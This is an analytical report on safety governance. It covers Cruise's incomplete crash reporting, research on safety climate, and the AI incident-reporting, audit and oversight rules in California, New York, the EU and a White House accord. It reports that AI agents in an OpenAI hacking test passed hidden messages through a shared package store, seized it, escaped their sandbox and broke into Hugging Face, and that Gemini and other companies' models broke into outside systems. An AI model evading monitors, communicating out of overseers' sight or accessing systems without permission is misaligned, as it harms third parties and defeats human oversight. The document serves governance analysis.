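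Cruise's first two written reports to NHTSA omitted the dragging, although NHTSA requires a description of events before, during and after a crash. Cruise had assigned the reports to a paralegal who did not know about the dragging. Fenrick and the communications director had to approve the first report, and a supervising lawyer revised it, but nobody discussed adding the dragging. For the ten-day report, the paralegal asked colleagues whether there was any news of the incident and how the pedestrian was. One replied "Unfortunately no", meaning only that there was no news of her condition. The paralegal took this as the answer to both questions and filed the same account without a lawyer's review. The third report, in November, mentioned the dragging, after General Motors had urged Bleich to look into it.

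The written reports would almost certainly have been corrected by a form that had separate boxes for before, during and after the crash and had to be signed by the engineer who analysed the crash. The briefings would have been harder to fix, because at least one senior lawyer in the room already knew the facts. Requiring staff to state every known injury-causing event aloud before playing any video might have been enough to fix them.

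Cruise's leaders also made choices that better paperwork would not have changed. They were preoccupied with press stories that wrongly blamed their car for the first collision. After they learned of the dragging, they decided not to correct the company's public statement, and press staff kept telling journalists that the car had stopped immediately. When safety engineers asked whether to ground the fleet until they had a fix, chief executive Kyle Vogt and the chief operating officer decided not to, citing the cars' overall safety record.

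Quinn Emanuel blamed poor leadership, bad judgement, weak coordination and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators. It did not find that staff had set out to mislead anyone. But the firm worked for Cruise and General Motors and did not interview the regulators, so this finding is less reliable than an independent agency's would be. Quinn Emanuel marked the report as legally privileged, but Cruise published it in January 2024, after an administrative law judge ordered the company to file a copy with a settlement motion.

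### What it cost Cruise

By January 2024, Vogt and two other senior executives had left. Cruise said nine more people, including leaders from its legal and government-affairs teams, had left because of its response to the crash. It also created the post of chief safety officer, which suggests it had not had one before.

In 2024 Cruise agreed to pay NHTSA $1.5 million over its incomplete reports. It also accepted a $500,000 criminal fine and admitted giving the agency a false report to influence an investigation, which is more serious than what Quinn Emanuel found. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024, after investing billions of dollars in it. GM cited growing competition and the cost of expanding, so the crash was not the only reason. Still, losing its permit and the regulators' trust hurt Cruise far more than the fines did.

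### Whether safety culture predicts accidents

At the NTSB's hearing on the Uber crash, Sumwalt called the failures of the car and its operator symptoms of an "ineffective safety culture", according to IndustryWeek's *Uber Self-Driving Car Unit's Safety Culture Slammed by NTSB* (2019). Almost any company's culture looks bad after a death, so a measure of culture is useful only if it can tell dangerous companies from safe ones before they have accidents.

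The usual measure is a survey of safety climate, which is the staff's shared perception of safety in an organisation. Dov Zohar proposed the idea in 1980. A typical survey asks staff whether managers take safety seriously, whether colleagues report problems and whether training is adequate. One tool for construction companies has 37 indicators in eight areas, according to *SEIR model and simulation research on unsafe psychological state propagation*.

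Better safety climate scores usually go with safer behaviour. *Enhancing hospital safety*, a study of hospital staff, found a path coefficient of 0.62 between climate and safety performance. With the other factors in the model held constant, a climate score one standard deviation higher went with a performance score 0.62 standard deviations higher. But safety performance in such studies usually means behaviour such as following rules, and an employee can follow every rule and still have an accident. The researchers also warn that nobody has firmly established that a good climate causes the safer behaviour.

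One reason for doubt is reverse causation, because an accident can change what people say about their workplace. *Association between the safety climate and occupational injury*, a Korean survey, covered 5,512 workers, of whom 1,875 described a poor safety climate and 77 had been injured in the past year. Even if climate had no effect on injuries, the survey would show a higher injury rate among workers reporting a poor climate if 15 of the injured had thought worse of their employer afterwards and changed their answer from good to poor.

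| Answer in the survey | Workers | Injured | Injury rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poor climate | 1,875 | 41 | 2.2% |
| Good climate | 3,637 | 36 | 1.0% |

The totals are real, but the division of the injuries is invented. Workplaces with a poor safety climate would appear more than twice as dangerous, even though climate had made no difference. Researchers can reduce this problem by measuring climate first and then counting the injuries that follow. In 2010, Jeremy Beus and colleagues pooled studies of both kinds. They found that injuries predicted an organisation's safety climate better than its climate predicted injuries, though each predicted the other. Among the survey measures, staff's view of managers' commitment to safety predicted injuries most reliably.

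Most research on safety climate comes from workplaces such as building sites, factories and hospitals, where injuries are common enough to count. Very little covers software companies, and no published study has compared safety climate at AI developers with their later accidents. The Uber and Cruise cases don't provide that comparison, because investigators examined the companies only after something had gone wrong. A developer could begin to gather this evidence by surveying its teams every few months and comparing the scores with later incidents, provided someone outside those teams counts the incidents.

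### How far the comparison with AI developers goes

The pressure to expand was much the same. Uber's unit was about three years old at the time of the crash. The director of the DMV was already due to visit Cruise the morning after its collision to discuss a larger fleet. Outsiders also depended on what companies chose to publish. NTSB's *Investigative Outcomes and Recommendations* criticises self-driving companies' voluntary safety reports to NHTSA, many of which lack meaningful technical information. Raters of AI developers' safety frameworks have a similar complaint.

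A road crash, however, is much easier to observe than most AI failures. It happens at a known time and place, usually in front of witnesses, and police and an ambulance arrive within minutes. Even so, the DMV says it learned of the dragging from another agency, and the public learned of it four days later from a local politician. OpenAI did not know for days that its models had broken into Hugging Face. An AI developer that handled its regulators as Cruise did could probably keep an important fact from them for much longer.

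Uber could put a person in every car, but an AI developer that runs thousands of agents has to rely on automated monitors and a few people who respond to their alerts. Those people face the same problem as Uber's operator, because a monitor that is nearly always right gives them little reason to look closely. Uber eventually dealt with this by checking whether its operators were watching the road. An AI developer could do something similar by sending its on-call staff occasional unannounced false alarms and recording how many people stopped the test.

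## What laws and commitments now require inside AI companies

American regulators could fine Cruise over its incomplete crash reports because self-driving car companies were already required to report crashes. AI developers had no similar duty in the United States until 1 January 2026, when California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. In the European Union, a code of practice explains how developers can comply with the AI Act, and in August 2026 the European Commission gained the power to enforce the duties the code covers.

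### What developers must do internally

SB 53 applies to companies that have trained, or started to train, a model with at least 10²⁶ computing operations. Its strictest rules are for those that also had more than $500 million in revenue the year before. The safety chapter of the EU code applies to companies that signed it, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI. Meta declined to sign, so it must show another way that it complies with the AI Act. *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026) summarises both sets of rules for laboratory staff.

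| Subject | SB 53, for large developers | EU code, for signatories |
|---|---|---|
| Responsibility | Describe how the company governs its safety work | Assign people to oversee, own, monitor and check serious risks |
| Written framework | Publish it and follow it | Follow it and give it to the EU's AI Office |
| Directors | See employees' reports every quarter | Oversee risk through the board or a similar body |
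| Incident reports | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| Employees who give warnings | No retaliation, and an anonymous channel | No retaliation, and freedom to challenge risk decisions |
| Internal use | Send the state summaries of risk assessments, normally every quarter | Assess risks during development as well as at release |

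New York's law is much like California's, but developers will have only 72 hours to report an incident and will need more detailed frameworks.

SB 53 doesn't require a chief risk officer, an internal auditor or a board committee on risk. The EU code comes closer to the three lines model, because it separates the people who own a risk from those who monitor it and those who give the board independent assurance. Signatories can decide which posts do this work, but they must keep their risk staff independent and give them incentives to estimate risks correctly. Paying those staff bonuses for meeting a launch date would be hard to reconcile with that requirement.

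The code also requires outside evaluators for most new frontier models, but not for one that is about as safe as an earlier model. It recommends giving evaluators at least twenty business days with a model before release. In 2024, OpenAI reportedly compressed its safety tests of GPT-4o into about a week.

Under SB 53, employees who work on catastrophic risks can report a danger anonymously. The company must update them every month and show the reports, with its responses, to its directors every quarter. If the two OpenAI employees who asked for closer monitoring had used such a channel, their warning would have reached the directors even though executives had rejected it. But the channel covers breaches of SB 53 and specific, substantial dangers to the public from a catastrophe, so poor monitoring of a hacking test might not qualify. A quarterly report could also come too late, since only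 two months passed between the agents' first message to one another and the break-in at Hugging Face.

### Following a process and reaching a safe result

Most of these duties require a developer to have a process. It must say which capabilities it considers dangerous, how it tests for them and what it will do if it finds them, and then it must do what it said. A duty to reach a safe result would instead make the developer responsible for a dangerous model even if its procedures were good. To use invented figures, one company could strengthen its safeguards once a model solves 20% of a set of hacking tasks, another could wait until 60%, and both could comply fully with SB 53.

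A stricter California bill, SB 1047, would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm and required them to be able to shut their models down, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024. An early draft of SB 53 would have required developers only to say whether they could shut a model down, which an analysis for the California State Assembly called "a disclosure requirement only". The California Legislature's *California SB 53* (2025) acknowledges that safety will still depend partly on developers "taking due care".

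The best argument for this approach is that nobody yet knows what number to put in a stricter law. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report with Scott Singer as lead writer, warns that lawmakers may entrench rules that don't work if they act early, but that people may be seriously harmed if they wait. SB 53 is meant to produce evidence for better rules later. The report's contributors know the field well, but not all are independent of it. One now works at the California office that receives incident reports, one at Anthropic and one at OpenAI.

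The EU code goes further, because signatories may continue developing or releasing a model only if they find its risks acceptable. However, each company writes its own criteria for "acceptable".

AI developers' safety frameworks used to be only promises. In California, a large developer that violates its own framework can now face a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, though only the attorney general can sue for it. That maximum is 0.2% of a year's revenue for a company just large enough to face it, and a far smaller share for OpenAI or Google. The EU can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide revenue.

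### Whether OpenAI had to report the intrusion

OpenAI voluntarily disclosed its part in the Hugging Face intrusion. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* explains that SB 53 did not require a report because the law covers only incidents that kill or injure someone or cause catastrophic harm, and excludes the kind of safety evaluation OpenAI was running.

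The incident may also be reportable under another category that Kodama and Chen list, in which a model deceives its developer in order to subvert the developer's controls. Nobody has to be hurt, but the statute requires the behaviour to show a materially increased risk of catastrophe, and it exempts evaluations designed to elicit such deception. ExploitGym was designed to elicit hacking rather than deception, and the agents first left messages for one another during a training run, so the exemption may not apply. OpenAI's lawyers could reply that agents that used a shared package store weren't deceiving anyone, and that a break-in at one company is far from the law's definition of a catastrophe, which is more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. The law's wording supports both readings, so a cautious compliance officer would have reported the incident.

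The AI Act has a similar gap. Its definition of a general-purpose model leaves out models used for research and development before they go on the market. OpenAI never meant to sell the research model that did most of the damage, although a version of GPT-5.6 Sol was also involved. In any case, the Commission couldn't yet enforce the Act's duties for general-purpose models in July.

If all three sets of rules had been in force and had clearly covered the agents' escape, the deadline would have depended on the day OpenAI "discovered" it.

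| What OpenAI's responders knew | California, 15 days | EU, 5 days for a serious security breach | New York, 72 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27 June: agents were using the package store as a message board | 12 July | 2 July | 30 June |
| 5 July: agents had seized control of the store | 20 July | 10 July | 8 July |
| 20 July: agents had Hugging Face credentials | 4 August | 25 July | 23 July |

The agents broke into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July. Counting from either of the first two dates, the EU and New York deadlines would have required a report before the break-in. California's would have required one during the break-in or after it. An official who received the report would probably not have stopped the tests within days. The requirement would have helped earlier, because someone at OpenAI would have had to find out what the agents had been doing before describing it to a government.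 Nobody seems to have done that before the tests resumed on 7 July.

KQED asked in July how many other developers had kept quiet about similar escapes, since only OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed any. By then, Google's Gemini had broken into three companies.

### The private lawsuit and OpenAI's agreement with California

OpenAI also faces a class action over the intrusion. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* cites a Wired report that the legal group Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology and the law firm Gerstein Harrow filed it in San Francisco. They allege that OpenAI broke a state law against unauthorised access to computers, and that it is no defence to say the models acted on their own.

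The computer law applies to a person who "knowingly" gains access without permission, and knowledge could be the hardest part to prove. Nobody at OpenAI knew at the time that the agents were inside Hugging Face. The plaintiffs could point to the sightings in May and June, but knowing that agents had reached the internet doesn't amount to knowing that they were breaking into a particular company. Since January 2026, another California law has stopped developers from arguing in their defence that an AI caused the harm autonomously. That helps the plaintiffs, but they would still have to prove what OpenAI knew.

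The case could reveal useful information whoever wins, if it goes far enough. OpenAI hasn't said who approved the restart on 7 July or what that person had read, and a court can order a company to hand over records that would show this. Much of the public evidence about OpenAI's safety approvals in 2023 came from Musk's unsuccessful suit.

The October 2025 agreement that let OpenAI restructure as a for-profit company imposes further duties. It gives the Safety and Security Committee the power to halt a release, and it requires the for-profit company's directors to consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' returns, when they decide a safety question. The requirement on directors is stronger than anything in SB 53 because it affects the decision itself. But a power to halt releases is poorly suited to stopping a test of a model that OpenAI never intended to release, and the directors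 can use it only if someone tells them about the danger.

### The White House commitments

On 29 September 2026, the heads or senior executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed a two-page accord with President Trump. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes its four layers. First, companies should have controls that monitor their models during training and use, including controls to keep the models from hacking other systems. Second, an internal team should check that these controls work. Third, an outside auditor or evaluator should check them independently. Fourth, an independent board committee should receive reports from everyone involved and make sure that someone fixes the problems.

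On paper this fills most of the gaps that SaferAI found in developers' governance, including the lack of internal auditors and board risk committees.

The accord had no dates, so the companies and the administration agreed on some in December. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists them.

| Deadline | What each company committed to |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Create a team of its own staff to watch over the safety of its models |
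| 31 December 2026 | Engage an auditor from outside the company |
| 31 December 2026 | Say which technical safeguards it will introduce, and when |
| 31 January 2027 | Adopt minimum standards for those safeguards |
| 31 January 2027 | Try to have a committee of independent directors meet and check whether the company is complying |

All of this is voluntary. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but according to Duball nobody announced a way to enforce it. The administration's Super Intelligence Force, which agreed the dates, has no statutory authority (Stan, 2026, *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*). In October the task force told developers to report incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). A developer that ignored the instruction might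 lose the administration's goodwill, which matters to companies that want government contracts, but the task force could not fine it.

The wording is also loose enough that a company could probably meet the December deadline by renaming a team it already has. In September, companies promised a team to check that the controls worked, while the December list has a team to "monitor model safety". Monitoring models for bad behaviour is itself a control, and someone else should check whether the people doing it respond to alerts.

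Companies are supposed to hire an auditor a month before they have minimum standards for the auditor to check. An auditor who arrives early can learn the systems, but may also help write the standards and then have to judge their own work. There is no deadline for finishing an audit, and the board committee's meeting is only a goal.

### The directors' duty of oversight

Company directors have an older and more enforceable duty. Anthropic and OpenAI are both Delaware corporations, and Delaware law requires directors to make a good-faith effort to oversee the company. Directors can breach this duty by having no system for learning about serious problems, or by having one and consciously ignoring the problems it reveals. Shareholders can then sue them on the company's behalf.

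For years such suits almost always failed. That began to change in 2019, when the Delaware Supreme Court decided *Marchand v. Barnhill*. Blue Bell, an ice cream maker, had sold products contaminated with listeria, and three people died. Managers had received reports of listeria in the plants for several years. The board had no committee on food safety, no rule that managers must tell it about such reports and no regular time for discussing them. Blue Bell argued that it followed government food rules and that managers kept the board informed about operations in general. The court let the suit continue, holding that this did not show that directors had tried to monitor food safety, the most important risk for a company that made only ice cream.

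In 2021 a Delaware judge applied the same reasoning to Boeing, after two crashes of its 737 MAX had killed 346 people. According to the shareholders' complaint, no board committee was responsible for aircraft safety, directors didn't discuss it regularly, and they treated the first crash largely as a public relations problem. The judge refused to dismiss the main claims. The directors settled for $237.5 million, which their insurers paid. Neither case went to trial, so the courts decided only that the allegations, if true, could amount to a breach.

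Whether this duty covers AI safety is an open question, but there is a good argument that it does. The risk of a dangerous model is at least as central to Anthropic's business as the risk of listeria is to an ice cream maker's, and Anthropic's prospectus would make it difficult for its directors to claim otherwise. Delaware judges have been much less willing to hold directors liable for failing to foresee business risks than for failing to prevent lawbreaking. SB 53 strengthens the argument because a large developer that ignores its published framework now breaks the law.

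The duty would have the most effect at a company whose directors hear nothing about safety, because having no reporting system is itself a breach. It would be much harder to use against OpenAI's directors over the intrusion, because they have a safety committee and no public account shows that anyone told them about the message board or the two employees' emails. The executives who answered those emails are more exposed, because a Delaware court held in 2023 that officers also have a duty of oversight within their own areas. Shareholders would still have to prove bad faith, and an executive who honestly thought the monitoring was good enough would probably win.

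Any money from such a suit goes to the company, so Hugging Face, for example, would receive nothing. Directors therefore have a stronger reason to prevent disasters that cost shareholders money than to prevent harm to other people.

### Outside auditors and an industry standards body

An external auditor could give directors information that executives haven't filtered, but the accord doesn't define who may audit or what makes an auditor independent. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, warns that two developers could keep the same promise with audits of very different quality. An auditor might have helped design the controls, or might agree to leave the largest risks out of scope. Desai wants minimum qualifications, disclosure of business ties, published methods and independent reviews of the auditors' own work. Schellman sells such audits and would benefit from stricter rules on who can carry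 them out, but the accord does leave these gaps.

What an audit found at OpenAI would have depended on its scope. An auditor hired to examine ChatGPT's safeguards in June 2026 could have written a favourable and accurate report while agents were passing messages through the research network. An auditor free to choose a sample of security alerts and ask what staff had done about each might have noticed that nobody was connecting them.

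The auditor also needs both an accountant's skill in testing whether a control operated all year and an AI researcher's ability to judge whether it would stop a capable model. Desai describes a new product that combines the two by pairing SOC 2, a standard examination of a company's controls over customers' data, with quarterly technical tests of AI agents. It's a reasonable start, but a company that buys AI agents needs different information from a regulator worried about an unreleased research model.

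Someone also has to write the standards that auditors apply. Daws (2026), in *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force*, reports that the task force's chair, director of national intelligence Jay Clayton, may let the industry set up a self-regulatory organisation for safety and security. Clayton used to run the Securities and Exchange Commission, which oversees the best-known American example, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA). FINRA writes rules for stockbrokers, inspects the brokers, and can fine or expel them from the industry.

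An AI version of FINRA could move faster than Congress and draw on engineers that a government agency would struggle to hire. It could also pass on warnings about incidents such as Google's break-ins in May. But FINRA works because the law requires most brokers to belong to it and because a government agency can overrule it. The task force can't compel developers to join. A voluntary body would have to keep its least careful members from leaving, which tends to produce rules they already follow. With only six member companies, each would also know that a strict ruling against a competitor could later become a precedent against itself.

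### Whether the rules have produced more than paperwork

Critics can find support in California's first year. xAI revised its framework to comply with SB 53 in December 2025, and six months later it dropped its numerical limits for release. There is no evidence that the law caused this, but it gives developers a reason to be vague. The attorney general can easily show that a company missed a published number, but would find it much harder to show that a risk was not "acceptable". Anthropic wrote a separate compliance framework for California and kept its more ambitious Responsible Scaling Policy voluntary. This is a sensible way to limit legal risk, but it keeps the company's most demanding promises out of the document that has legal force.

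The law has also brought out less evidence than its authors hoped. Most of what the public learned in 2026 about failures inside AI companies came from journalists or from reports the companies chose to publish. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, told KQED that the law was still strong but the work wasn't finished. *Trust but Verify* concludes that California needs to make sure the government receives enough information about serious incidents.

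Some of the benefits may not be visible to outsiders. Developers send their incident reports and summaries of internal risks to the state confidentially, and the state's first annual summary of incidents isn't due until 2027. A risk manager may also have won an argument this year by pointing out that the company's framework was now legally binding, without outsiders knowing. The publication rule has had at least one visible benefit, since outsiders could compare the two versions and see what xAI removed.

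The evidence so far therefore supports changing what developers must report more than it supports giving up on reports. California could require a report whenever a model gets into a computer system that its developer has no permission to use, even if this happens during testing and no one is hurt. Staff could apply that rule without estimating the chance of a catastrophe. It would have covered the break-ins that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI have disclosed, and a developer could not easily satisfy it by writing a vaguer policy.
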